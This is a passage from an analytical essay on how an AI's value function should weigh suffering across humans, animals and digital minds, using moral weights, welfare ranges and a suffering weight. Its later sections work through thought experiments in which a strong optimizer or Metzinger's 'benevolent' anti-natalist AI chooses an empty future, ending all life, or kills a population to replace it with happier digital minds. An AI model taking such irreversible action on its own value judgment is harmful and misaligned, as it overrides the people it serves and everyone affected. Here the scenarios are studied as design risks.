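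- How intense can her pain be? A broken leg might be half as bad as the worst a hen can feel, and half as bad as the worst a person can feel, yet hurt the person more. This depends on the hen's welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states she can experience, which researchers usually give as a fraction of a human's.
- Does equally intense pain matter equally, whoever has it?

Research could in principle show whether hens are sentient and how intensely they feel, but whether equal pain matters equally is a value choice. Unitarians think it does. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the opposing view of the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who weights each interest by the moral status of whoever has it. Kagan thinks status comes in degrees and depends on a being's psychological abilities and potential. Suppose a woman and some pigs are in equal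 pain, and each pig has a fifth of her status. A designer who agrees with Kagan would treat the woman first unless there were more than five pigs, while a unitarian would treat the pigs first if there were at least two.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considers views like Kagan's "very hard to defend". One difficulty is that psychological abilities also vary among people, so a man with severe dementia might count for less than his doctor. Taking potential into account would raise the status of infants but not his. Kagan also accepts that a being with superhuman abilities could have a higher moral status than humans, though some philosophers think nothing could. A designer who adopts graded status because it ranks people above pigs may therefore later have to rank a machine above people.

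The moral weight r in V covers both welfare range and moral status, but the two belong in different places when k isn't 1. The five pigs at the veterinary clinic had agony scoring 10, an r of 0.1 and a k of 2, for a total of 50. That is right if 0.1 is their moral status. If 0.1 is their welfare range, and 10 means the worst a pig can feel, then their agony has an intensity of only 1 on the human scale, and the total is 5 × 1², or 5. A designer can avoid the confusion by writing each hour of suffering as

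p × status × (welfare range × s)^k

### From animal traits to welfare ranges

The most detailed estimates of welfare ranges come from Rethink Priorities, which studied 11 farmed species in 2021 and 2022. Its researchers assumed unitarianism. They also assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. Since nobody can measure a hen's pain directly, they looked for traits that might accompany intense feelings. Pleasure and pain may help an animal recognize what is good or bad for it, compare very different options, or learn. If so, animals that have richer thoughts, make more complex decisions and have more varied emotions might also feel pleasure and pain more intensely.

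Everything else in the project depends on that conjecture, but the opposite could be true. An animal that learns slowly might need stronger pain to learn the same lesson.

The researchers reviewed the literature on more than 90 traits, such as parental care and having a concept of oneself, and judged how likely each species was to have each one. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how they turned these judgements into numbers. "Likely yes" meant a probability between 75% and 100%, and "unknown" meant zero. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which each species had or lacked each trait according to these probabilities. Traits the researchers felt confident about counted five times as much as the others.

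Eight models converted the totals into welfare ranges, on the assumption that humans have every trait. Suppose the human total is 20 and a hen's is 12. A model that divides the hen's total by the human's gives the hen a range of 0.6, while one that cubes both totals first gives about 0.22. Another kind of model divides the total for traits linked to feeling by the total for traits linked to thought, so an animal with a simple mind can score higher than a human. The final mixture gave all eight models equal weight.

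Rethink Priorities also adjusted for the speed of experience. Some animals can see a light flickering when people see a steady glow, so they may fit more experience into each second. The group put the chance that this matters at 28%. Finally, it multiplied each animal's range by the probability that the animal is sentient.

| Species | Median, as a fraction of a human's range | 5th to 95th percentile |
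|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figure for chickens compares feelings at a given moment. People live much longer than chickens, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives ten years has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80.

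The intervals are more informative than the medians. A pig's suffering might count anywhere from 1/200 as much as a human's to slightly more, and Duffy notes that the intervals don't include uncertainty about the method itself. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders, but it is more confident about some broad comparisons. It gives a 65% chance that humans and the vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other, assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient.

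A designer who cares mainly about suffering needs to know how far a welfare range extends below zero, rather than its total width. Suppose a human's range runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. Reducing the hen's suffering from half the worst she can experience to a quarter of it gains 1.25 units. If her range runs from −9 to 1 instead, the width is the same, but the gain is 2.25 units. Rethink Priorities also defines the best human state as the average welfare of a healthy person, and the worst as equally far below zero. Taken literally, this means that torture could lie far below the bottom of the range, because few people would accept a day of torture for one ordinary healthy day.

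### Problems with the estimates

The published figures already include the probability of sentience. This is easy to overlook because the broad comparisons assume that the animals are sentient. A designer who enters 0.031 as a shrimp's r and then multiplies it by a p of 0.31 counts the doubt about sentience twice, and gives the shrimp less than a third of the weight that Rethink Priorities intended.

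The probabilities of sentience also have weaknesses. Duffy started from three researchers' earlier estimates, then raised or lowered them depending on whether an animal showed more signs of sentience than unconscious processes in humans do. An exponent controls how far this evidence moves the estimate, and she calls its value "somewhat arbitrary". Nobody had made earlier estimates for salmon or carp, so she used the ones for crabs. The evidence then moved the median for salmon only from 0.311 to 0.327. A reader of the version that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that this explains much of the fishes' low scores, and the arithmetic supports this. If salmon were as likely to be sentient as chickens, at about 0.9, their score would rise from 0.056 to roughly 0.15, above the score for bees. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees outscore salmon,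 but kept the result because it saw no principled way to change it.

Gaps in the research distort the estimates in both directions. Treating "unknown" as "absent" lowers the scores of little-studied animals. But few studies report that an animal lacks a trait, which probably makes the scores too high. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify a discount of 25% to 50%, but not 90%. It also concedes that recording traits as present or absent is crude, since a hen's care for her chicks then counts the same as a human parent's care for a child.

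Some readers reject hedonism because they think freedom, achievement and love also make a life go well. Rethink Priorities replies that this might reduce its animal estimates by about two-thirds, but not much more. The objection matters less than it might seem for the painkiller system, because even if a person has more to lose than a hen, that doesn't make a broken leg hurt her more. If the pain also makes her lose a career or a friendship, that loss belongs in another term of V.

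The Welfare Footprint Institute's pain categories already reflect how much attention a pain takes. A forum reader argued that a hen in Excruciating pain has no attention left for anything else, so it may be wrong to shrink her pain again by multiplying it by her welfare range. He would give all species the same range and take more care over which category an animal's pain belongs in. But pain could take up all of two animals' attention and still be more intense in one of them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain more of this all-consuming experience.

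None of these disputes would last long if researchers could check a welfare range against an independent measurement. Rethink Priorities admits that they can't.

### Counting neurons instead

A simpler method weights each animal in proportion to its number of neurons. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, lists several advantages. Researchers can in principle measure neuron counts, they correlate to some extent with mental abilities that may matter morally, and using them is better than ignoring animals.

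A pig has about 0.5% as many neurons as a human, a chicken 0.24%, a salmon 0.016% and a shrimp 0.0001%, according to Duffy's figures. Ranking animals by neuron count moves octopuses from third place to first, just ahead of pigs, and puts silkworms above both shrimp and black soldier flies. The comparison between animals and people changes most. Suppose k is 1 and the system can spare one person, ten chickens or 200 shrimp an hour of pain, each at the same fraction of the worst pain it can feel.

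| Source of the weights | One person | Ten chickens | 200 shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' medians | 1 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Neuron counts | 1 | 0.024 | 0.0002 |

The order reverses completely. Switching from one method to the other makes a chicken count 136 times less and a shrimp 31,000 times less.

Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* concludes that no straightforward evidence links differences in neuron counts to abilities that matter for welfare. Much of the brain also has little to do with feeling. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large part of the human cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people. Rethink Priorities still thinks neuron counts deserve some weight alongside other evidence.

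Duffy tested adding neuron counts as a ninth model with the same weight as each of the others. The chicken's average fell only from 0.368 to 0.326, although its 5th percentile fell from 0.086 to 0.002. No model with a weight of one-ninth could have lowered the average by more than a ninth, even if its value for chickens was zero. The effect is very different when worth is measured in chickens instead of humans. Neuron counts make a human worth 410 chickens, so a weight of one-ninth adds about 46 chickens to a human's average worth.

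### The two-envelope problem

Suppose a chicken's suffering is equally likely to count 0.01 or 1 times as much as a human's. If human suffering is the unit, the chicken's suffering counts 0.505 times as much on average. If chicken suffering is the unit, the human's suffering is equally likely to count 100 times or 1 times as much, which averages 50.5, so the chicken's counts about 0.02 times as much as the human's. The choice of unit alone changes the answer about 25-fold. If the system has to choose between helping one person and helping ten chickens in the same kind of pain, it will help the chickens if it uses the human unit and the person if it uses the chicken unit.

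The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. Someone who picks one may reason that the other is equally likely to hold half or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times her own amount, so she should swap. But the same reasoning would favor swapping if she had picked the other envelope.

An exponent makes the problem much worse. If the uncertainty is about the intensity of the chicken's pain, and k is 2, the possible weights are 0.0001 and 1. The human unit still gives about 0.5, but the chicken unit gives about 0.0002, which is 2,500 times smaller.

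One calculation holds the intensity of the human's pain constant, and the other holds the chicken's constant. Suppose a human's pain is known to have an intensity of 10, and a chicken's is equally likely to have an intensity of 0.1 or 10. The chicken's average is 5.05, which is 0.505 of the human's. If instead the chicken's pain is known to have an intensity of 10, and the human's is equally likely to have an intensity of 10 or 1,000, the human's average is 505 and the chicken's pain is about 0.02 of that. Each answer is correct for its own case, so a designer who uses one being's pain as the unit is claiming to know how intense that being's pain is.

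This supports using the human unit when only the chicken's feelings are in doubt. People know what a broken leg feels like to them, and new research on chickens would not change that. The human unit works less well if theories of consciousness also disagree about how much humans feel, and it fails for moral disputes, such as the one between Kagan and the unitarians. A unitarian might think that everyone's pain matters as much as Kagan thinks a human's does, or only as much as he thinks a chicken's does, and the two views share no unit that would settle which.

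Another solution uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the two possibilities and takes the square root. This gives 0.1 with the human as the unit and 10 with the chicken as the unit, so either way human suffering counts ten times as much. But if the designer adds even a tiny chance that chickens feel nothing, the geometric mean is zero. She can account for that chance in p instead, but she also needs a reason to act on a geometric mean, because a system that does so no longer picks the option with the highest expected value.

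Medians don't depend on the unit either. If a chicken's median is 0.332 humans, a human's is about 3 chickens. But a median doesn't reflect how extreme the less likely possibilities are. A creature with a 49% chance of suffering as much as a human and a 51% chance of feeling nothing has a median of zero. In Duffy's results with neuron counts included, a shrimp's median is 0.029 but its average is 0.19, more than six times as much.

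A designer could also give both hypotheses the same total stakes. With one human and one chicken, she would divide 1 point between them under each hypothesis, then average. The human gets 0.99 points and the chicken 0.01 under one hypothesis, and each gets 0.5 under the other, so the chicken is worth about 0.34 humans. But how much a chicken's broken leg matters would then depend on how many other chickens there are. With ten chickens, each is worth only 0.1 humans, and with a hundred, 0.03.

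| Method | Worth of one chicken, in humans | Chickens needed to outweigh one human |
|---|---|---|
| Average with the human as the unit | 0.505 | 2 |
| Average with the chicken as the unit | 0.02 | 51 |
| Geometric mean | 0.1 | 11 |
| Equal stakes, one human and one chicken | 0.34 | 3 |

The designer could keep the hypotheses separate and act only when they all imply the same choice. They all imply that more than 100 chickens outweigh one person, but they conflict for every number from 2 to 99, and in those cases she would need a general method for handling moral uncertainty. The most defensible course is probably to use the human unit for doubts about what animals feel and to treat doubts about moral status separately.

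### Whether an AI system can suffer

The designers may eventually have to ask whether the painkiller system itself can suffer. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, give a formula for the risk from a type of AI system:

net suffering risk = p(C) × n × d

The risk is p(C) × n × d, where p(C) is the probability that the system is conscious, n is the number of such systems, and d is how badly each might suffer. Suppose researchers run ten million copies of a model to study the course of depression, a use the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has warned about. If p(C) is 1% and d is 5, the risk is 500,000, the same as for 100,000 people who are certain to suffer that badly.

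Each term is harder to estimate than it looks. A conscious system might not be able to suffer. Metzinger also requires that it have a model of itself, have unpleasant states, and be unable to recognise those states as mere representations. The probability that a system meets all these conditions can be much lower than p(C). The number n is also unclear. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by the philosopher David Chalmers to argue that one widely used model might contain one possible subject for every active conversation. If ten million people are talking to it, n could be 1 or ten million.

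In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will matter morally by about 2035. They describe two ways this could happen. Consciousness may be enough for moral standing, and AI systems may soon process information in ways that could be enough for consciousness. Alternatively, robust agency, a developed capacity to plan and reason about what to do, may be enough for moral standing even without consciousness. They claim only that neither possibility is negligible. They ask AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for relevant features, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

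In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and argue that some existing systems have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. One of their examples is a character controlled by a language model in a simulated town. Given the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, the character invited every resident and asked them what they would like to do there. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, cancelling the party might be bad for this character. V gives the cancellation no weight unless the character feels something, but a designer who counts preferences, as Oesterheld does, might have to give it some.

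Wrongly treating an AI system as a mere object could cause suffering on an enormous scale, because companies can copy software cheaply. Long and colleagues compare this with farming and animal research, which kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates a year. People have been slow to accept evidence that these animals can suffer. The opposite mistake would divert money and care from people and animals to machines that feel nothing. It might also lead governments to restrict monitoring or deceptive tests of AI systems, which would make dangerous behaviour harder to find.

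Fernandez and colleagues judge that wrongly denying AI consciousness would be worse than wrongly attributing it, and they favour caution. Long and colleagues accept that argument for animals but think that both mistakes could be grave for AI. Their position is more convincing for the painkiller system, because supplies are limited and giving AI the benefit of the doubt can leave less for patients. If the system spends a tenth of the health budget on the comfort of its own servers, and they feel nothing, patients stay in pain for no benefit.

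### What experts believe

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The researchers' median estimate of the probability that some AI system has subjective experience was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The survey predates today's models, and AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness.

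The researchers' average for 2024 was 12.5%, far above their median, because a minority gave high probabilities. A designer who used the average instead of the median in the risk formula would get a risk 12 times as large. The median researcher also said they would need to be 65% confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long have proposed a threshold of 0.1%.

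Chandaria and colleagues, who include Google DeepMind researchers, show how much assessments of consciousness depend on theory. Their model combines evidence about a system with a judgement about which level of description matters for consciousness, from outward behaviour down to the organisation of a living body. A human scores 1, a thermostat scores 0, and a fly scores highly because of how its body and nervous system work. Current language models score anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The researchers warn that this range illustrates how sensitive the result is to those assumptions and isn't an estimate of the true range. They also discount language models' statements about their own feelings, since training makes the models reproduce human conversation whether or not they feel anything.

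### Super-beneficiaries

Some digital minds might have far stronger claims on resources than any human. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and a super-patient if it has superhuman moral status. Only a graded view of moral status, like Kagan's, allows for super-patients, but super-beneficiaries are possible on a unitarian view too.

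Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which super-beneficiaries could arise. Digital minds could reproduce as fast as people can build hardware, and they might need very few resources to live. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. They might also think thousands of times faster than humans. If what matters is satisfying preferences, engineers could create minds that want only something trivial, such as a universe with at least fourteen stars.

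Engineers might also create feelings more intense than any human's. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because an animal can lose everything in a few seconds in a fire, but no single meal gains it nearly as much. Digital minds need not have that imbalance. But cheap copying, high speed and a wide range of feeling could produce extreme suffering as efficiently as wellbeing. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's could experience almost six weeks of agony in an hour, so V has to count time as the sufferer experiences it.

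The size of mind that would produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources is also uncertain. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most, and insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humanity. A few giant minds would produce the most if welfare grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds the size of ours were the most efficient.

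They propose a compromise that would give super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Someone who wants only to maximise total welfare would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be very rich because digital minds would have made the world so much wealthier. But an AI that maximised V would not divide resources this way, because giving everything to the super-beneficiaries scores slightly higher. Designers would have to protect the human share with a separate rule.

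### When one estimate decides everything

An uncertain weight can determine what an AI does when it is multiplied by a huge number of beings. People eat about 69 billion chickens a year, according to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*. Long and colleagues estimate that farming, research and similar industries kill trillions of invertebrates each year. Suppose an AI can spare one of three groups an hour of pain: every person alive, 69 billion chickens or a trillion shrimp. The pain is the same fraction of the worst that each being can feel. The totals below are in billions of human hours, with k at 1.

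| Source of the weights | 8 billion people | 69 billion chickens | 1 trillion shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile | 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities, median | 8 | 23 | 31 |
| Rethink Priorities, 95th percentile | 8 | 60 | 1,149 |
| Neuron counts | 8 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

Whether the AI puts people or shrimp first depends on how much weight it gives a shrimp's suffering, and nobody can check what that weight should be. Averaging over the possible weights doesn't solve this, because even a small chance of a high weight can decide the result. If there is a 1% chance that each of a trillion insects counts as much as a person, and a 99% chance that they count for nothing, together they count on average as much as 10 billion people, more than the 8 billion alive. The same is true of a trillion AI systems that have a 1% chance of being conscious and would suffer as humans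 do if they were. Under Moret's proposal, which gives a say to every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, such estimates would also decide who had most of the influence.

A designer could tell the system to ignore any creature whose chance of sentience is below one in a thousand. If the chance for those insects rose from 0.0009 to 0.0011, they would go from counting for nothing to counting as much as 1.1 billion people. She could instead limit the share of resources any one group can receive, but she would then have to choose the limit and decide whether shrimp and crabs are one group or two.

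The choice of k also affects which species comes first. Suppose a shrimp has a 31% chance of being sentient and a welfare range of 0.1 if it is, which reproduces Rethink Priorities' median of 0.031, and a chicken has a 90% chance and a range of 0.37. If k is 1, shrimp come first with a total of 31 billion, followed by chickens with 23 billion and humans with 8 billion. If k is 2, the worst pain a shrimp can feel is a hundredth as bad as the worst a human can feel, not a tenth. The shrimp total falls to 3.1 billion and the chicken total to about 8.5 billion, which puts chickens just ahead of humans. If k is 3, the chicken total falls to about 3 billion and humans come first. A designer who raises k to protect patients in agony also lowers the priority of every animal that feels less intensely than humans do.

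## What a powerful AI would do when suffering is weighed against happiness

Once designers have chosen k and the moral weights, they can say how much suffering an outcome contains. They still have to choose the suffering weight w, which sets how much happiness would make up for that suffering. The painkiller system seldom needs w, because nearly everything it can do relieves one pain or another, but an AI that influenced how many beings will ever exist and how they will live would need it constantly.

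Suppose such an AI can bring about one of three futures. In the large future, people and digital minds spread across many star systems, with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering among those whom every protection fails. In the small future, they live on only a few well-guarded worlds, with 500 units of happiness and 0.1 units of suffering. In the empty future, nobody is left to feel anything. The suffering figures already include k.

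| w | Large future | Small future | Empty future | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 499.9 | 0 | Large |
| 555 | 445 | 444.5 | 0 | Large |
| 556 | 444 | 444.4 | 0 | Small |
| 4,999 | −3,999 | 0.1 | 0 | Small |
| 5,001 | −4,001 | −0.1 | 0 | Empty |

### Why a small change in w can change everything

Raising w from 555 to 556 halves the happiness in the world and removes nine-tenths of the suffering. Raising it from 4,999 to 5,001 ends all life. The scores hardly change in either case. A committee that saw scores of 444 and 444.4 would call it a tie and look for another reason to choose, but a strong optimizer, meaning a system that searches widely and takes whatever scores highest, acts on any difference, however small.

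The AI also has no reason to compromise. If it made half the star systems large and kept the other half small and guarded, the result would score halfway between the two plans and could never beat the better one. Twenty governments with twenty different values of w would probably still produce a mixture.

The jumps depend on the available options as well as on the optimizer. Suppose the AI could choose any level of protection, and each further cut in suffering reduced happiness by more than the last, so that happiness equals 1,000 times the square root of suffering. For any w above 500, the highest-scoring amount of suffering is then 250,000 / w². At a w of 1,000, the AI would choose a quarter of a unit of suffering and 500 units of happiness. Raising w from 555 to 556 would cut suffering by only 0.4%, and the AI would never choose the empty future. But this requires worlds that are almost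 free of suffering and still contain some happiness. If every inhabited world carries some minimum risk of agony, a high enough w makes the AI jump to the empty one.

A change in k can greatly lower the thresholds of 556 and 5,000. Suppose the figures above assume a k of 1, and all the suffering in these futures has an intensity of 100. With k at 2, the large future contains 100 units of suffering and the small one 10, so the thresholds fall to about 5.6 and 50. A designer who chose a w of 60 would get the large future with k at 1 and the empty one with k at 2.

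### The case for equal weight

Classical utilitarians set w at 1. They may consider 10^20 happy lives as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, according to *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017).

One reason to agree is that the intensity scores should already reflect how bad agony is. If the worst pains are far stronger than the best pleasures, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, then s will be much larger for those pains, and setting w above 1 counts their intensity twice. Another reason is that people themselves accept some suffering for greater happiness. A hiker accepts an hour of cold and blisters, 1 unit of suffering, for a view that gives her 2 units of happiness. With w at 3, an AI would score her outing at −1 and prefer that she stay home.

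Someone who favours a high w can answer that the hiker chose her blisters, whereas the victims in the large future did not choose to suffer so that others could be happy. I think this is a good answer, but it can't be represented in V, which counts a trade within one person's life the same as a trade between two people's lives.

The symmetry between suffering and happiness also requires a measure of happiness that doesn't already assume the symmetry. If a designer defines one unit of happiness as whatever people would accept in return for one unit of suffering, w is 1 by definition, and she learns nothing about how the two compare.

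### The case for a high w

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, argues that suffering involves an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, which have no counterpart in joy, so it is not simply the opposite of happiness. He connects this with the common intuition that helping someone who suffers is more urgent than making a contented person happier. The intuition supports a weight w above 1, but it gives no reason to choose 5 over 5,000.

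Sotala and Gloor collect four other views that put preventing suffering first. They would change V in quite different ways.

- Prioritarians hold that an improvement matters more the worse off the person is. That calls for extra weight on bad lives, which w does not provide.
- Some people want to make people happy but see little value in making happy people. They would help a million people in pain before creating ten million happy ones. If they give no weight at all to the happiness of beings who don't exist yet, and everyone in the large and small futures is new, then H is zero in both and any w above zero favours the empty future.
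- Some hold that nothing can counterbalance suffering as bad as torture. They reject a finite w for such suffering.
- Epicureans and many Buddhists see happiness as the absence of suffering. On this view pleasure is good because it drives out craving and discomfort, so H has no value of its own.

A designer who simply sets w at 1,000 to honour all four would satisfy none of them exactly.

### Refusing any exchange rate

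Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, refuses to trade happiness against suffering because he thinks there is no happiness to weigh. He says that he has never noticed having an experience that was above neutral, and that his major accomplishments mainly brought relief. He thinks people who report real joy may be sincere and just label the same experiences differently. That is hard to refute, but it is a weak basis for an AI's values, because most of the people affected would label some of their experiences as above neutral.

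Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a similar refusal from premises that many people who value happiness would accept, though he doesn't endorse the conclusion. He compares whole lives. A tortured life is terrible overall, and a lousy life falls just short of being worth living. Two premises do most of the work:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
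- However many good lives one adds to the world, adding enough lousy lives along with them makes the world worse.

He also assumes that one can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

The first step of the argument goes from ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million lousy ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million lousy ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number, not just a million, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives.

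By the second premise, some number of lousy lives would outweigh a galaxy full of good lives. One tortured life is worse than that many lousy lives, so it would outweigh the galaxy too. The same holds for any amount of happiness.

Anyone who uses V with finite weights has already rejected the first premise. If a tortured life scores −1,000,000 and a lousy one −1, more than ten million billion lousy lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Many find it very hard to believe, but Mogensen suggests his argument may be a reason to accept it.

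He finds the other ways to avoid the conclusion less promising, with one exception. He can't take giving up transitivity seriously. If people unaffected by a choice could change how its outcomes rank, facts about ancient Egypt could affect whether we should have children today. Allowing that some populations can't be ranked leaves a weaker conclusion, that ten billion tortured lives outweigh any amount of happiness. He cites an estimate of 10^28 future people, so even that conclusion would count against the future unless each person's chance of a tortured life was below about one in a billion billion.

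The exception is to reject the second premise. A designer could record each life as a pair of numbers, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for minor comforts and discomforts, and give the first number priority. If a rich human life is (5, 20) and a broiler chicken's is (0, −2), no number of chickens outweighs the human. This matters when judging the world as it is, because most animals may have lives just below neutral. But an AI that followed the simplest version of the rule would ignore the discomfort of every chicken alive for the slightest gain in one person's autonomy. Mogensen also describes a version by the philosopher Jacob Nebel that is meant to require a non-trivial gain.

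Intuitions about stories don't settle the matter. In Ursula Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child, and many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks they are reacting to complicity in a wrong. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness. *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*, a reply from the Center for Reducing Suffering, objects that the child's misery, though horrific, is far milder than the worst suffering, and that destroying a city may be bad for reasons other than lost happiness.

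The reply mainly disputes Mogensen's claim that the biggest drawback of refusing to set an exchange rate between suffering and happiness is that doing so seems to support extinction. Someone can hold that no amount of happiness makes up for a tortured life and also that killing is bad in itself. Humanity might also go on to abolish suffering, and if life died out, it might evolve again in worse conditions. The reply also expresses doubt that extinction would be bad if it happened because everyone freely chose not to have children.

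These answers work well for a person with several values. An AI that ranked outcomes only by V would give killing no weight of its own, so only the answers about facts would apply to it, and those get weaker as the AI becomes more powerful. For example, the answer that life might evolve again fails if the AI can permanently prevent it.

### The world destruction argument

Strict negative utilitarians believe the right act is whichever leaves the least suffering. If someone could painlessly kill every sentient being, no one would suffer again, so on this view the killing would be right, even in a paradise where the only remaining suffering was one mild headache. The philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem of extinction in Swedish in 1955, as an objection to his own moral view, and R. N. Smart raised it in English three years later. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid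 the result by basing negative utilitarianism on needs instead of suffering.

Knutsson replies that people who reject negative utilitarianism for this reason often prefer a theory with the same flaw. Suppose a paradise contains 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering, and an AI can kill everyone in it and replace them with digital minds that will enjoy 1,001 units. A traditional utilitarian, who sets w at 1, must say that the AI should replace them.

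He then finds that the usual defences work no better for traditional utilitarians than for negative utilitarians. One defence is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice, but negative utilitarians can say this too. Killing only humans would leave wild animals to suffer with nobody to help them, and sentient life might evolve again. Using an AI to kill everyone would be especially risky from their point of view, because the AI might spread through space and create vastly more beings who suffer. Another defence is that people do most good by developing firm habits against killing. But such habits don't make a killing wrong if it would have the best results, and a machine has them only if it is trained to.

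He is less convincing when he claims that killing to prevent harm is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. His examples include putting down an injured animal, which benefits the animal, and a police officer shooting an attacker who is about to hurt someone. But killing most people in a paradise with one headache would neither benefit them nor stop them from hurting anyone.

The comparison holds up, so designers can't make a strong optimizer safe by keeping w low. V permits killing everyone at a w of 1 as well as at 5,001, because it has no term for killing. Forbidding such acts before the system ranks its options would do more for safety than any adjustment to w.

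### A benevolent AI that decides life should end

Metzinger describes an AI that reaches an anti-natalist conclusion without any fault in its design. It is far better than people at moral reasoning, and it fully respects the values they gave it, including their wish to maximise joy. It studies people's behaviour and finds that conscious beings suffer much more than they realise, and that they unconsciously value avoiding suffering above gaining happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more such beings came into existence.

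People in the story can't accept the AI's conclusion, because evolution gave them what Metzinger calls an existence bias, a readiness to do almost anything to go on living. Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, not to kill those already alive. Metzinger says the scenario is "not a prediction" and concedes that its factual premise may be false, or that people could make it false for themselves through meditation, drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the AI's help. Even if they did, wild animals would still suffer.

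Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, objects that the AI's conclusion depends on what its makers meant by doing ethics. If they had it infer values from people's choices, it could never find that people are biased, because their choices would define their values. If they had it work out what people would want after reflection, it might discount the wish to go on living, but the answer would depend on how its makers set up the extrapolation, as with CEV.

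In the three-future example, two AIs could reason perfectly from the same data and still pick different futures. Suppose people's ordinary choices imply a w of 100. An AI that takes those choices at face value picks the large future. Another AI treats the wish to live as a bias, corrects for it and gets a w of 6,000, so it picks the empty future.

Metzinger denies that there are objective moral facts for the AI to discover, and his AI only tries to make people's own intuitions consistent. That strengthens Gloor's objection, because if people still reject the AI's conclusion after hearing the whole argument, this is some evidence that the AI has misdescribed their values. The evidence is not conclusive, since slaveholders also rejected good arguments. Gloor proposes a future that as many value systems as possible can support, with comparatively little suffering and protection against catastrophic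 failure. He thinks this probably rules out universal anti-natalism.

### When a low w accepts vast suffering

With w at 1, an AI has the opposite tendency. Suppose it can create 10^20 lives, 99% of them happy and 1% as miserable as the others are happy. The total is 9.8 × 10^19, so the AI prefers this to creating half as many lives, all of them happy, and would do so for any w below 49. Yet 10^18 beings would be miserable, millions of times the number of humans who have ever lived. Populations this large are plausible by the standards of this literature. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds.

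They use the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for the danger of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. They distinguish three bad outcomes:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of a population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, at some point more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
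- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, that is true of all the people who will ever live.

How bad each one is depends on the value system.

| Value system | Astronomical | Net | Pan-generational net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Possibly acceptable for greater happiness | Possibly acceptable for greater happiness later | Never acceptable |
| Other theories that add up value | Possibly a necessary evil | Possibly a necessary evil | Something to avoid |
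| Rights-based theories | Bad if it violates rights | Bad if it violates rights | Bad if it violates rights |
| Suffering-focused views | A priority to prevent | A priority to prevent | A priority to prevent |

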